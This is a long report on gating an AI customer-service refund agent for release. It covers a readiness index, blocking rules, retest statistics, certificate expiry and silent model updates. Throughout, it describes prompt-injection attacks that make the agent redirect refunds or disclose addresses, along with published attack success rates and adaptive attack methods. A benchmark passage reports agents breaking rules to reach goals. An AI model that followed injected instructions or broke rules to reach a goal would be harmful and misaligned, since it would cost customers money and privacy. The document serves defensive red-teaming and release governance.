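A geometric mean punishes a weak dimension more than an ordinary average does. If the refund agent's governance score fell from 85 to 20, its ordinary average would be 73.8 but its geometric mean would be 62.6. With the paper's review threshold of 65, that is the difference between passing and failing. A high score elsewhere still helps, though, so the index needs a second step:

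Final score = the lower of the raw score and the cap

The cap is normally 100. If a hard-block condition applies, it drops to one point below the review threshold, which is 64. The conditions are:

- a prohibited use
- a critical safety failure
- resistance to hallucination below a required floor
- a breach in the use of tools
- a critical technical finding
- missing evidence of mandatory compliance
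- an unresolved governance finding
- a model that isn't capable enough for the risk

The refund agent has a raw score of 89.9, above the 85 needed for the top verdict, "ready". But the redirected refund is a critical finding, so the score becomes 64 and the verdict "blocked". An agent without a hard block gets "ready with caveats" between 65 and 85, and "not ready" below 65.

Missing evidence also blocks release. If a required dimension lacks enough evidence, the software marks the agent as incomplete and caps its score until somebody supplies it. This is clearly better than the average that rose when nobody scored supervision, and the shop should copy it.

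The software reports both the uncapped score, which Bousetouane calls the "gauge", and the capped score, called the "gate". Developers need the gauge because the gate may stay at 64 through several rounds of improvement. Managers should probably see the word "blocked" and the reason for it, since a score of 64 against a threshold of 65 makes it look as if the agent almost passed.

#### The test on 12 configurations

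To find out whether low scores predict failure, Bousetouane tested agents in healthcare and finance on three models: Llama 3 8B (weak), Llama 3.3 70B (mid) and Llama 4 Maverick (strong). Each combination of domain and model ran with both a poor setup, which had vague instructions and few guardrails, and a full one, for a total of 12 configurations.

The software ran 25 turns of adversarial tests, called traps, on each configuration and calculated the index from the results. It then ran a separate 10-turn exam with different traps. A configuration failed the exam if it had a release-blocking failure or more failures than its risk tier allowed.

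| Configuration | Evaluation score | Final index | Hard block | Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, weak, poor setup | 2 | 19.81 | Yes | Fail |
| Healthcare, weak, poor setup | 3 | 22.52 | Yes | Fail |
| Finance, mid, poor setup | 50 | 52.98 | Yes | Fail |
| Healthcare, mid, poor setup | 51 | 54.35 | Yes | Fail |
| Finance, strong, poor setup | 51 | 55.44 | Yes | Fail |
| Healthcare, strong, poor setup | 52 | 56.78 | Yes | Fail |
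| Finance, weak, full setup | 48 | 69.95 | No | Fail |
| Healthcare, weak, full setup | 52.04 | 80.00 | No | Fail |
| Finance, mid, full setup | 96 | 80.00 | No | Pass |
| Healthcare, mid, full setup | 99 | 90.63 | No | Pass |
| Finance, strong, full setup | 99 | 90.88 | No | Pass |
| Healthcare, strong, full setup | 99 | 92.17 | No | Pass |

The main result is an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.98. If every configuration that passed the exam is paired with every one that failed, AUC is the share of pairs in which the score is higher for the one that passed, with a tie counting as half. A score that orders every pair correctly has an AUC of 1.00, and random guessing gets about 0.50.

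Eight configurations failed and four passed, which makes 8 × 4 = 32 pairs. The index orders 31 correctly and ties on one, so its AUC is 31.5 ÷ 32 = 0.98.

The tie at 80.00 comes from rounding. The four dimension scores in the paper give 80.002 for the failing healthcare agent and 79.997 for the passing finance agent. The index therefore ranks the failing agent above the passing one, and the AUC is 31 ÷ 32 = 0.97. If the healthcare agent's Evaluation score had been 52 instead of 52.04, the order would have been right.

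#### Problems with the result

The cap of 64 didn't change any score in the table, because all six configurations with a hard block already had raw scores between 19.81 and 56.78. The experiment therefore didn't test the case the cap is meant for, an agent that scores high despite a serious failure, such as the refund agent.

Two configurations failed the exam without triggering a hard block, even though insufficient capability is one of the hard-block conditions. Both ran the weak model with the full setup and got "ready with caveats", which an organisation could reasonably read as permission to launch with some monitoring. In a larger run of 10,000 turns, weak models with the full setup failed 52% of the time. The traps are deliberately hard, so this isn't a failure rate for ordinary use.

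Evaluation alone also does better than the index. Every configuration that failed the exam has an Evaluation score of 52.04 or less, and every one that passed has at least 96. That puts all 32 pairs in the right order, for an AUC of 1.00. The paper reports 0.80. Several of its other comparisons don't match its own scores either:

| Score used | AUC in the paper | AUC from the paper's scores |
|---|---|---|
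| Evaluation alone | 0.80 | 32 ÷ 32 = 1.00 |
| Context alone | 0.88 | 27 ÷ 32 = 0.84 |
| Geometric mean of Evaluation and Context | 0.94 | 32 ÷ 32 = 1.00 |
| Ordinary average of all four | 0.94 | 31 ÷ 32 = 0.97 |
| Index without the cap | 0.97 | 31.5 ÷ 32 = 0.98 |
| Index with the cap | 0.98 | 31.5 ÷ 32 = 0.98 |

Bousetouane uses the reported figures to argue that capability in tests is not enough and that the whole index predicts failure better. The paper's scores don't support the second claim. The scores and the comparisons may come from different versions of the data, but then a reader can't tell which to trust.

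This still isn't a good reason to release agents based on their Evaluation score. The same software produced both that score and the exam, using similar traps, so one ought to predict the other. The configurations also differed so much that knowing only whether an agent had the poor or the full setup gives an AUC of 0.88. And an exam of this kind measures only behaviour, so it can't show whether anyone at the shop knows how to switch the agent off at 3 a.m. The experiment therefore can't settle whether governance belongs in a release decision.

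In the 10,000 turns, the mid model's failure rate fell from 49.8% with the poor setup to 0.5% with the full one, and the strong model's fell from 49.0% to 0.8%. The mid model with the full setup therefore failed far less often than the strong model with the poor one. A team with a blocked agent, at the shop or elsewhere, should look at the agent's instructions and tools before paying for a bigger model.

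### Blocking on open critical and high defects

The rule that forbids open critical and high defects is the best of the four to base a gate on. The capped score also blocks the refund agent, but only because of its list of hard blocks, which includes critical technical findings but not high ones. If the developers fixed the redirected refund and left the address disclosure, the agent would stay blocked only if someone classed the disclosure as a safety failure or a tool-use breach.

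Microsoft has a red-team requirement for agents but leaves each organisation to define how severe a finding must be to block one. The shop could block only on critical defects, which would reduce disputes because many of the graders' arguments are about the line between medium and high. But the agent could then go live while still giving a customer's home address to anyone with the order number, and the shop can't undo that disclosure.

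Like the bug bar, the rule is easiest to meet by not looking for defects, so the gate also needs a minimum level of test coverage. The rule would also pass an agent with twenty medium defects, even though together they might make the agent useless. It would pass an agent that refused every refund too, since that agent would never send money to the wrong person. A minimum pass rate for ordinary emails is a sensible extra condition, provided a high pass rate can't be used to excuse a defect.

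### The objection that every useful agent would fail

Many people who build agents would say this rule is impossible to meet. If skilled attackers can always find a prompt injection that works, any agent with a useful tool has a critical defect, and a thorough red team will find it. The organisation would then have to block every such agent or use a less thorough red team.

The premise is well supported. Contestants broke every model in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. ITPro reports that OpenAI's red-team work on the ChatGPT Atlas browser pointed to a long-term security problem.

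Anthropic's browser agent reads web pages and acts on them for the user, so anyone who can put text on a page can try to control it. Anthropic first offered the agent as a limited preview and then improved its safeguards. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* gives the success rates of an attack program that adapted to the agent and had 100 attempts in each environment.

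| Model | No safeguards | Earlier safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The improved safeguards mattered more than the choice of model, since Sonnet 4 with the improved safeguards was safer than Opus 4.5 with the earlier ones. Even so, a 1.4% attack success rate is still a meaningful risk when an attacker can try again, and Anthropic called prompt injection "far from a solved problem".

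#### Rates in 2026

Newer models are much harder to attack. In July 2026, The Decoder reported that browser attacks on Claude Opus 5 had failed in all 129 test scenarios when Anthropic ran the model in its own software. By the formula for clean runs, this excellent result is still compatible with successful attacks in about 2.3% of similar scenarios. OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

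Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results on a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,804 attacks, chosen because they had worked on several models. A single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time. With 15 attempts, the success rate was 1.0% overall and 4.1% for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Among other developers' models, the lowest rate with 15 attempts was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%.

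The results of the card's coding test are less reassuring. Gray Swan trained an attack program against earlier Claude models on 40 scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against the newer models. The detectors in the table look for injected instructions in the material the agent reads.

| Model, with extended reasoning | Successful attempts, no detectors | Scenarios broken, no detectors | Successful attempts, with detectors | Scenarios broken, with detectors |
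|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 beats Opus 5 on the benchmark but does worse here. Anthropic points out that real attackers rarely get to practise on the exact target or make so many attempts unnoticed. An attacker who emails the refund agent can do a fair amount of both, because the agent replies.

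Adding new attacks can also change a model's published rate. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark after 15 attempts, while the September card gives 4.8%. In between, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report, which probably explains most of the difference. Anthropic has since released a successor to Fable 5.1, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so a shop choosing a model in December should look for that model's own results.

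### Getting a useful agent through the gate

The premise is therefore close to true for many agents, but the rule needn't block all of them, because severity depends on harm. If an attacker persuades the model to pay an outsider but the payment tool can't make that payment, the attack has succeeded against the model without causing critical harm. The best reply to the objection is to change what the agent can do.

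#### Removing the permission

The refund tool currently accepts any destination for the money. The shop could rebuild it so that the agent supplies only an order number and an amount, and the payment system refunds the card used for the purchase. The tool should take the card from the payment company's record of the sale. The shop's customer record is less safe because the agent has permission to change it, and an attacker could persuade the agent to do so before the refund.

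TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends giving agents only the access their tasks need and having ordinary code check every tool call against what the user is authorised to do. At the shop, that code could require a login and release an order's details only to the email account that placed the order. The agent would then never see the stranger's address, so an email could not trick it into revealing it.

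The drawbacks are modest. Customers whose cards have expired would need help from an employee, and some would find the login annoying. A customer could still lie about a missing parcel, but would get back at most what they had paid, and the shop would know who they were. The reviewers would have to grade this kind of fraud as a separate finding.

#### Human approval

TechRepublic also recommends requiring human approval for payments, data exports and destructive actions. If the shop applied that to every refund, it would lose most of the benefit of the agent. Approval is more practical for unusual cases, such as refunds to somewhere other than the original card. Perhaps three customers a day need one, and an employee has time to phone all three.

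An employee who sees hundreds of requests is likely to approve almost anything. Penligent cites Anthropic's figure that users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been fine, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but Anthropic connects it with approval fatigue. The red team should test the employee along with the agent by including a few forged requests among the real ones. If the employee approves half of the forged requests, an attack that worked 4% of the time without review will still work 2% of the time, and the defect is still critical.

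#### A maximum success rate

The shop could also accept a small attack success rate, as long as the rule states how many tries the attacker gets. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt the figure was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. The same agent could therefore pass or fail a 20% limit depending on the number of tries. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed, so some tasks must have been much harder to attack than others. It is better to measure the rate over many tries than to calculate it from one.

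The limit should apply to the upper end of the confidence interval. For n attempts, the 95% upper bound is about 3/n with no successes, 4.7/n with one and 6.3/n with two. To show that a rate is below 0.1%, the red team needs roughly 3,000 attempts with no successes, 4,700 with one or 6,300 with two. One success in 1,000 attempts gives an observed rate of 0.1%, but the true rate could plausibly be almost five times that.

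A maximum rate works better for accidents than for attacks. The shop could reasonably accept an error rate below 1% on questions about the return period, because customers don't keep asking until the agent gets it wrong. Attackers do keep trying, and even if the agent stopped after 20 refunds to new destinations a night, an attacker whose email reliably works could take 20 × $200 = $4,000. The cap might justify lowering the defect from critical to high, but a high defect still blocks activation.

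#### A release to a few users

Anthropic's preview exposed fewer people to a browser agent that still had known weaknesses. A small release like this can reveal problems that testers missed, but it is still an activation.

A small release would help the refund agent less than a browser agent, because anyone can write to the shop, while an attacker can reach a browser agent only through a page that one of its few users visits. Limiting the trial to 50 customers helps only if the mail system sends the agent nothing from anyone else, and the shop needs to check that senders can't forge those customers' addresses. Even then, the critical defect remains open, so the shop should combine a small release with one of the other changes and certify the restricted version separately.

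Some agents will still be blocked despite these replies. A general browser agent that can use someone's email and bank account needs the permissions that make an injection critical. The rule would have blocked such an agent in 2025 at 1.4% as well as at 7.6%, and some users would have gone without something they wanted. A company can still decide that the benefit is worth the risk, but it should do so through a waiver that names the person who accepts the risk, rather than by raising the permitted rate until the agent passes.

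### A sample rule

The shop's rule for agents at the standard level could look like this:

1. **Scope.** This rule applies to every agent version before it receives live credentials, including for pilots. Changes to the rule apply only to versions whose testing has not begun.
2. **Critical defects.** Any open critical defect blocks activation. No score, pass rate or launch date overrides this.
3. **High defects.** Any open high defect also blocks activation, unless a named person has signed a waiver for it.
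4. **Medium and low defects.** These do not block activation, but each needs an owner and a repair date. Ten open medium defects count as one high defect.
5. **Disputed grades.** The higher grade applies until the head of finance settles the dispute.
6. **Low success rates.** A low success rate does not reduce the grade of an attack unless a fixed limit restricts the number of attempts and testers have failed to get round it.
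7. **Coverage.** The red team must make at least 299 varied attempts in each required cell of the coverage table and spend 40 hours on skilled human testing.
8. **Missing evidence.** An untested required cell, a missing log or an ungraded finding counts as an open high defect. No waiver is available until the evidence exists.
9. **Ordinary work.** The agent must handle at least 95% of ordinary test emails correctly. A higher figure does not make up for a failure under any other line.
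10. **Switching off.** An employee outside the building team must have stopped the agent in a test, and the record must show when.

Under this rule, the redirected refund blocks the agent at line 2 and the disclosed address blocks it at line 3. The wrong return period and the rude replies each need an owner and a repair date.

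## Retesting fixes and setting the expiry date

The refund agent has two blockers, the redirected refund and the disclosed address. Testers have to show that a fix works before the shop closes either one. That is hard because the email that redirected a refund had failed 96 times out of 100 even before any fix.

PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle payment cards, contains the basic idea. When a penetration test (an authorised attack on a system) exposes a weakness, the company corrects it and repeats the test to verify the correction. CompliancePoint's *PCI DSS v4.0 Vulnerability Scanning and Penetration Testing Requirements* reproduces the wording, which is in requirement 11.4.4. An agent's behaviour varies from run to run, so its retest needs more steps:

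1. **Reproduce the failure.** Testers send the original email to the unfixed version until it works again.
2. **Apply the fix** and change nothing else.
3. **Repeat the same attack** on the fixed version.
4. **Try new variants** that the developers haven't seen.
5. **Rerun the wider suite**, which means all 14 required cells of the coverage table and the ordinary emails.
6. **Have someone other than the fixer close the defect.**

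The first step is necessary even when the team already has the red team's report, because the supplier may have updated the model since then. If so, the attack may have stopped working by itself, and a clean run after the fix would be no evidence that the fix works. If the attack succeeds 4% of the time, sending 100 emails gives a 98% chance of seeing it work at least once. Huo and colleagues point out that testers can reproduce a failure only if they control, replay or at least log the random parts of a run, and that current test frameworks offer little help with this. The shop should therefore keep the full trajectory of every failure, along with the model's version and settings.

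The wider suite checks whether a fix has caused new problems. For example, an agent that has learned to treat account numbers as suspicious may start refusing honest customers whose cards have expired. The shop's blocking rule requires every version to meet the coverage minimum, so a program repeats all 4,186 attempts and the human testers spend another 40 hours. Because this takes so much work, it makes sense to test each fix separately in steps 3 and 4 but run the wider suite once, on a version that contains both fixes.

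Schellman says the firm that found a flaw usually also retests the fix, though PCI DSS requires only that the tester be qualified and organisationally independent of the system. At the shop, the freelance tester runs the retest and the head of finance closes the defect. A second tester would be useful for the new variants, since the first has probably already tried their best ideas.

### What a clean retest proves

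If the fix did nothing and the attack still succeeds 4% of the time, a retest of 30 trials has a 29% chance of showing no failures (0.96 to the power 30). With 100 trials, the chance is 1.7%. Even 100 trials may be too few, because the 4% is only an estimate. The original four failures in 100 were compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1.1% to 9.9%.

| Trials in the retest | Chance of a clean run if the rate is still 4% | If it is 2% | If it is 1.1% |
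|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 29% | 55% | 72% |
| 100 | 1.7% | 13% | 33% |
| 299 | Under 0.001% | 0.2% | 3.7% |

If the original rate was really 1.1%, a 100-trial retest would pass a useless fix a third of the time. The middle column also covers a fix that halved a 4% rate, and a 100-trial retest would pass that fix about one time in eight.

The before-and-after comparison is also weaker than it looks. If the fix did nothing and four failures occurred somewhere in the 200 trials, all four would fall in the first hundred, before the fix, about 6% of the time. With 299 retest trials instead of 100, that chance drops to 0.4%.

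By the formula for clean runs, zero failures in 100 trials means that the success rate of that particular email, under those test conditions, is probably below 3%. But an attacker who sent 6,000 emails in a night would still collect $36,000 at a 3% rate and $12,000 at 1%, and 100 trials would miss a 1% rate more than a third of the time.

*AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents whose behaviour varies, adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", to pass and fail for when evidence is thin. In its worked example, an agent has to pass at least 85% of the time. After 50 trials, the lower end of the confidence interval is 78.9%, so the verdict is inconclusive until somebody runs more trials. The shop can use the same three verdicts when it retests a fix against attacks. One successful attack means the fix has failed, 299 clean trials mean it has passed this step, and a shorter clean run is inconclusive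 and leaves the defect open.

The shop also has to count every retest. If the fix did nothing and the developers are allowed to run a 30-trial retest three times, they have a 65% chance of getting at least one clean result to show the head of finance. After a failed retest, the developers therefore have to change the fix before they test again, and after three failed fixes they have to remove the permission instead of rewording the instructions again.

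### Fixes that learn the test case

Suppose the developers add the line "Never send a refund to an account number given in an email" to the agent's instructions. The original attack now fails 299 times in a row. But when the tester moves the account number into an attachment, the agent pays, because the developers blocked only the original test case and didn't fix the underlying weakness.

Repairs to ordinary code can fail in the same way. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026), coding agents wrote patches for security flaws in applications built on language models. One flaw let harmful web code in a model's output reach a chat program's screen. The patch cleaned messages on their normal route and blocked three versions of the attack, but a message already in the program's own wrapper took a different route and got through. Another patch rejected a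 list of dangerous keywords, but it also rejected harmless queries containing a word such as "attach". Relatively few patches failed both the security tests and the ordinary ones, so a team that ran only one kind would have accepted some bad repairs.

*AutoRed* (2025) measured how well a fix works on attacks it wasn't built on. The researchers retrained Llama 3 8B, a small model, on 2,000 attack prompts from their own generator, then tested it on harder prompts from the same generator and on prompts from elsewhere. The model improved significantly on prompts that resembled its training data. The attack success rate fell by 25.2% on one outside set and barely changed on another. The model is old and the prompts were written to get harmful text rather than refunds, so the numbers won't transfer to the shop. The design will still apply, because it separates attacks used to build the fix from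 new ones.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) attributes this brittleness to training examples that cover too few attack strategies. If so, training on thousands of rewordings of one attack would still leave a model vulnerable to other strategies. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that even a patch meant to make a model forget a behaviour can leave traces that come back when someone paraphrases the request.

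The simplest protection is to keep some attacks secret. The developers get the original email, its log and a description of the weakness, but the testers hold back their variants until the retest. Once a variant succeeds, the developers need to see it, so it goes into the permanent test set and the testers write a replacement.

A program can write many of the variants. In *GPT-Red* (2026), researchers took tasks that their attack model had not trained on, removed the human-written attacks and had the model write new ones. The model's attacks succeeded more often than those of the human red-teamers and the other methods compared, and they varied even within a single task. The researchers still expect that people may find classes of attack the model would not generate.

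The attacker's query budget also affects the result. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that the most robust model it tested, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but only 66% at the largest budget. A tester who stopped at 150 queries would have missed about three-fifths of the attacks that worked at the largest budget. Each of the shop's 299 variants is a single email, so the testers should also pick the few most promising and make several hundred attempts to improve each one.

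#### Which fixes to accept

A fix in ordinary code deserves more trust than a new instruction to the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a program that tried to extract secrets protected by nine defence setups. It made more than 20,000 attacks and learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's code, which checked each reply before the user received it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

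That filter's task was easier than most, because a program can search a reply for a secret it has been given. The filter could not have judged whether a customer was lying about a parcel. But the redirected refund is also easy to catch, since a program can check where the money is going. Defences written into the prompt held up badly when Nasr and colleagues had people attack them, with 265 successful attacks on one and 178 on another.

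After the failed instruction, the shop rebuilds the refund tool so that it can pay only the card used for the purchase. A developer can now test the main claim without the model, by sending the tool a false destination and confirming that the tool rejects it. The email attacks are still necessary, but they now test whether there is a way around the tool.

### A retest schedule

A defect found in a live agent needs a repair deadline. An open blocker on an agent that hasn't gone live harms nobody, so the team can fix it on whatever schedule suits its launch plans.

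Existing schemes differ widely in how long they allow for dealing with a flaw. Young's *Vulnerability Management for PCI DSS*, written for the council that sets the payment-card rules, summarises those rules. Version 4.0.1 of the rules is current, though the council invited comments on it in June 2026. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) sets out rules that become mandatory on 7 December 2026 for cloud services sold to the US government. The table gives FedRAMP's deadlines for flaws that, like the refund agent's, are likely to be exploitable and reachable from the internet.

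| Scheme | Most serious flaws | Next grade down | Routine checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS | Install the patch within a month of its release | The company sets the deadline, for example 60 days | A passing outside scan every three months, and a penetration test every year and after significant changes |
| FedRAMP, Class C | 2 days | 4 days | Every 14 days for parts likely to drift |
| FedRAMP, Class D | 12 hours | 2 days | Every 7 days for parts likely to drift |

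Classes C and D correspond to the older labels "moderate" and "high", according to Knox, a vendor. The provider has five days to evaluate a Class C finding and two days for Class D before the repair period starts, so a 12-hour repair period in Class D can end two and a half days after discovery. The repair times are recommendations, and a provider can meet them by reducing the harm a flaw could do without removing the flaw. Federal agencies have a similar rule for their own systems. HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive* reports that a June 2026 directive from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, cut the repair period for the most dangerous flaws to three days. The directive lets agencies defer the less risky ones.

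Even 12 hours is far too long for the redirected refund, because at 30 refunds an hour an attacker could take $72,000 in that time. Those deadlines have to allow for systems that an agency can't simply switch off, but the shop can turn off one tool and let employees issue refunds by hand. It therefore sets a short deadline for containing a serious defect and leaves the permission off until the retest passes.

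| Grade | Live agent at the standard level | Live agent at the strict level | Clean trials needed to close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Remove the affected permission within 1 hour | Within 15 minutes | 299 repeats and 299 new variants (2,995 of each at strict) |
| High | Remove it within 1 day | Within 4 hours | The same |
| Medium | Fix and retest within 30 days | Within 14 days | 100 repeats and 100 new variants |
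| Low | Fix and retest within 90 days | Within 60 days | 100 repeats |

The standard column also applies to agents at the basic level, except that the person who approves an agent's work can contain a defect by rejecting the drafts. Rude replies occurred in 2% of trials, so a fix that did nothing would still pass 100 repeat trials 13% of the time. The shop can accept that risk for a low-severity defect.

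Overnight, the one-hour limit is only real if an alarm wakes somebody or the software can switch off the refund tool by itself.

### Expiry by time and by change

Tuan and Sanyal's Trust Certificate has a rule for each kind of expiry. The freshness rule sets a maximum age:

t(now) − t(certified) ≤ Δt(max)

The version-binding rule ties the certificate's signature to a hash of the agent's code (a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the code does), the model version and the version of the ontology behind the tests. Changing any of the three invalidates the certificate. Another rule stops one agent from using another's certificate. Tuan and Sanyal present all of these as design requirements, which their pilot did not test. The organisation chooses the maximum age used in the formula.

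Binding the certificate to a version is clearly right, but three items are too few for the refund agent.

| Change that ends the certificate | Example at the shop | Would the three bound items reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier replaces the model | Only if the version name changes |
| Prompt | A manager adds a line about goodwill refunds | Only if the hash covers the instructions |
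| Tool | The refund tool starts issuing gift cards | Only if the hash covers the tool's code |
| Permission | The refund limit rises from $200 to $500 | Not if the limit is a setting in the payment system |
| Data source | The agent starts reading messages from a marketplace | Not if someone connects it through a setting |
| New class of attack | Criminals hide instructions in photos of damaged goods | No, because nothing at the shop has changed |

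The shop can deal with the middle four by hashing everything it controls, including the instructions, tool definitions, limits and list of data sources.

New content from an existing source is harder to classify. The agent reads customer records, which gain new notes every day. *Evaluate*, part of an Australian government standard for AI systems, warns that a system that learns while running changes its behaviour without any formal update, and calls for more rigorous monitoring. A certificate that ended with every new note would be useless, so the shop ends it only when the agent starts reading a new kind of source, and relies on regular checks for new content from existing sources.

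A person has to judge whether an attack belongs to a new class. The shop might define a new class as an attack that has worked on a comparable agent, could reach this one and has no row in the coverage table. A reworded email doesn't count. The tester looks for new classes each month, and the head of finance decides whether each attack found qualifies.

### What model updates do to test results

An organisation can't count on a newer model being safer, though it often is. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios and measured how often the agents broke a rule to reach a goal. The rate fell in five families and rose in four. Grok's rate rose from 40.0% to 62.8% between versions 4.1 and 4.20, and GPT's rose by 14.9 percentage points. Those two increases were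 too large to attribute to chance, but chance could explain several of the smaller changes in both directions.

An average attack success rate can hide an increase for one type of attack. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which covers eight releases, attacks on newer GPT models succeeded 4% less often when they used text alone and 18% more often when they included images. If the shop lets customers send photos of damaged goods, a retest that uses only plain emails could show an improvement even though the agent has become easier to defraud.

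A supplier can also update a model at any time without changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same model name. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A certificate that recorded only the name would have looked valid throughout.

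Asking for a dated model version should help, though perhaps not always. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment with a version of GPT-4o dated August 2024. Eight runs in May 2026 showed a strong effect, but in eight runs of the same procedure in June the effect was exactly zero. The researchers checked the procedure and the model name, and concluded that a silent update was the only plausible explanation. A fault in their own software also seems possible, since eight results of exactly zero are odd. They describe the finding as having a "shelf life measured in weeks" and accept that one case doesn't establish a general law.

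*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports different results over an even shorter interval. A database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 one day and failed one the next. The researchers suspect an unannounced change by the supplier, but a single failure could easily be due to chance.

#### A daily check for silent changes

The shop can look for such changes with a statistic from *RADE* (2026), a framework for deciding when a system should answer, abstain or ask a person. It compares the outcomes that two versions choose for the same requests:

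D = the probability that g₁(x) ≠ g₂(x)

Here x is a request, and g₁ and g₂ give the outcome each version chooses, such as "refund", "refuse" or "escalate". Each morning, the shop runs 500 old emails through an isolated copy of the agent and counts how many outcomes differ from those on the day of certification.

Some outcomes will differ even if nothing has changed. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same questions again, the answers differed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time, respectively. The shop therefore runs the certified agent twice before activation. If 15 of the 500 outcomes (3%) differ between the two runs, the shop might switch off the refund tool on any day when more than 30 differ. The shop counts a failure to run the check as a defect, just as FedRAMP does with failures in a provider's own detection process.

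A major limitation of D is that it doesn't detect changes in the content of an answer. If an agent starts giving customers the wrong return period, it is still choosing "answer", so D stays the same. *RADE* recommends scoring the content as well, and testing each update on fresh requests along with the permanent set.

#### How long a fixed set of attacks stays useful

There is little evidence on how quickly a test set loses value, which can happen because the agent changes or because attackers change their methods. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* offers a small comparison on the second cause. An attack program from a 2025 framework broke 2 of 80 scenarios, while the paper's own program broke 6 with a budget of 25 queries. Those counts are too low to estimate a rate of decay.

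Choosing a maximum age is therefore a matter of judgement. The shop uses 90 days at the standard level and 30 at the strict level, though the evidence does not show that 90 is better than 60. Ninety days matches the quarterly schedule of payment-card scans and AIUC's technical tests, and it is short enough that the testers will remember how the agent works.

### Changes approved in advance

Under strict version binding, correcting a spelling mistake in the agent's instructions ends the certificate, so people will save up their changes or make them without telling anyone. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced a similar problem with medical devices that use AI, because their makers want to improve them after approval.

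The FDA's answer is the predetermined change control plan, which *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks, including their combined effect. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

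According to FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the policy, a manufacturer documents a change and goes ahead with it if the plan lists the change and the change followed the plan's methods and met its performance targets. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to assess the change under the usual rules, which in most cases will mean a new submission. A plan belongs to the device version the FDA authorised it with, so a significant change outside the plan requires a new plan as well.

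Full recertification gives better evidence because people attack the changed agent, but it takes the shop 40 hours of skilled work each time. A plan takes less work. However, even a small edit can have unpredictable effects on an agent, so the shop can't assume a change is safe just because it only alters wording. It has to base its plan on what the changed agent does in tests.

The plan could cover corrections to the returns policy, changes of tone and new opening hours. For each change, a program reruns the 4,186 attacks and the ordinary emails. If any attack succeeds, or the score on the ordinary emails is below 95%, the plan no longer covers that change. New models, tools, permissions and data sources always need full recertification. The shop would have to amend its blocking rule so that a version changed under the plan can rely on the human testing of the certified version.

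Confident AI's *Gating Red Teamed AI Agents with Governance Gates*, a vendor's guide, describes running the attacks immediately before each release, so that the results apply to the build about to ship. The gate accepts only results from the approved application, model and attack settings, because a team could otherwise test a harmless stand-in.

Many small changes can add up to a different agent, so the shop compares each new version with the one that people attacked, rather than with the previous one. The FDA has a similar rule for medical devices. When a manufacturer shows that a new device is equivalent to an older one that has a change plan, it must compare the new device with the older one as it was before any changes under the plan. An agent version that passes gets an amended certificate with its own hash and the original expiry date.

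### When a live agent's certificate lapses

The shop could shut the agent down, reduce its permissions or allow a grace period. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a framework for managing risk in agents, requires the organisation to suspend the agent at once if certification lapses because the supplier has released a new model version. The organisation can reinstate the agent only after it passes the gate again, and nobody can waive this requirement for agents in the top two risk tiers.

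FedRAMP (2026) is more lenient in moving cloud services to its new rules. A provider that misses the December date can keep its certification until 7 March 2027 if it follows a corrective plan and FedRAMP notifies all agencies. After that, FedRAMP revokes the certification. This extension applies to a single transition and is a poor model for routine expiry, because teams would plan around the later date if every certificate came with an extra three months.

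The reason for the lapse should decide the response. An agent whose certificate reached its 90th day yesterday is about as safe as it was the day before, and shutting it down would leave customers without replies for no great gain. After a change, the tested agent no longer exists, so the earlier results offer much less comfort. The shop's rule looks like this:

- **The date has passed.** The agent loses the refund tool and the ability to send email or edit records. It drafts replies, and employees send them and issue the refunds. There is no grace period.
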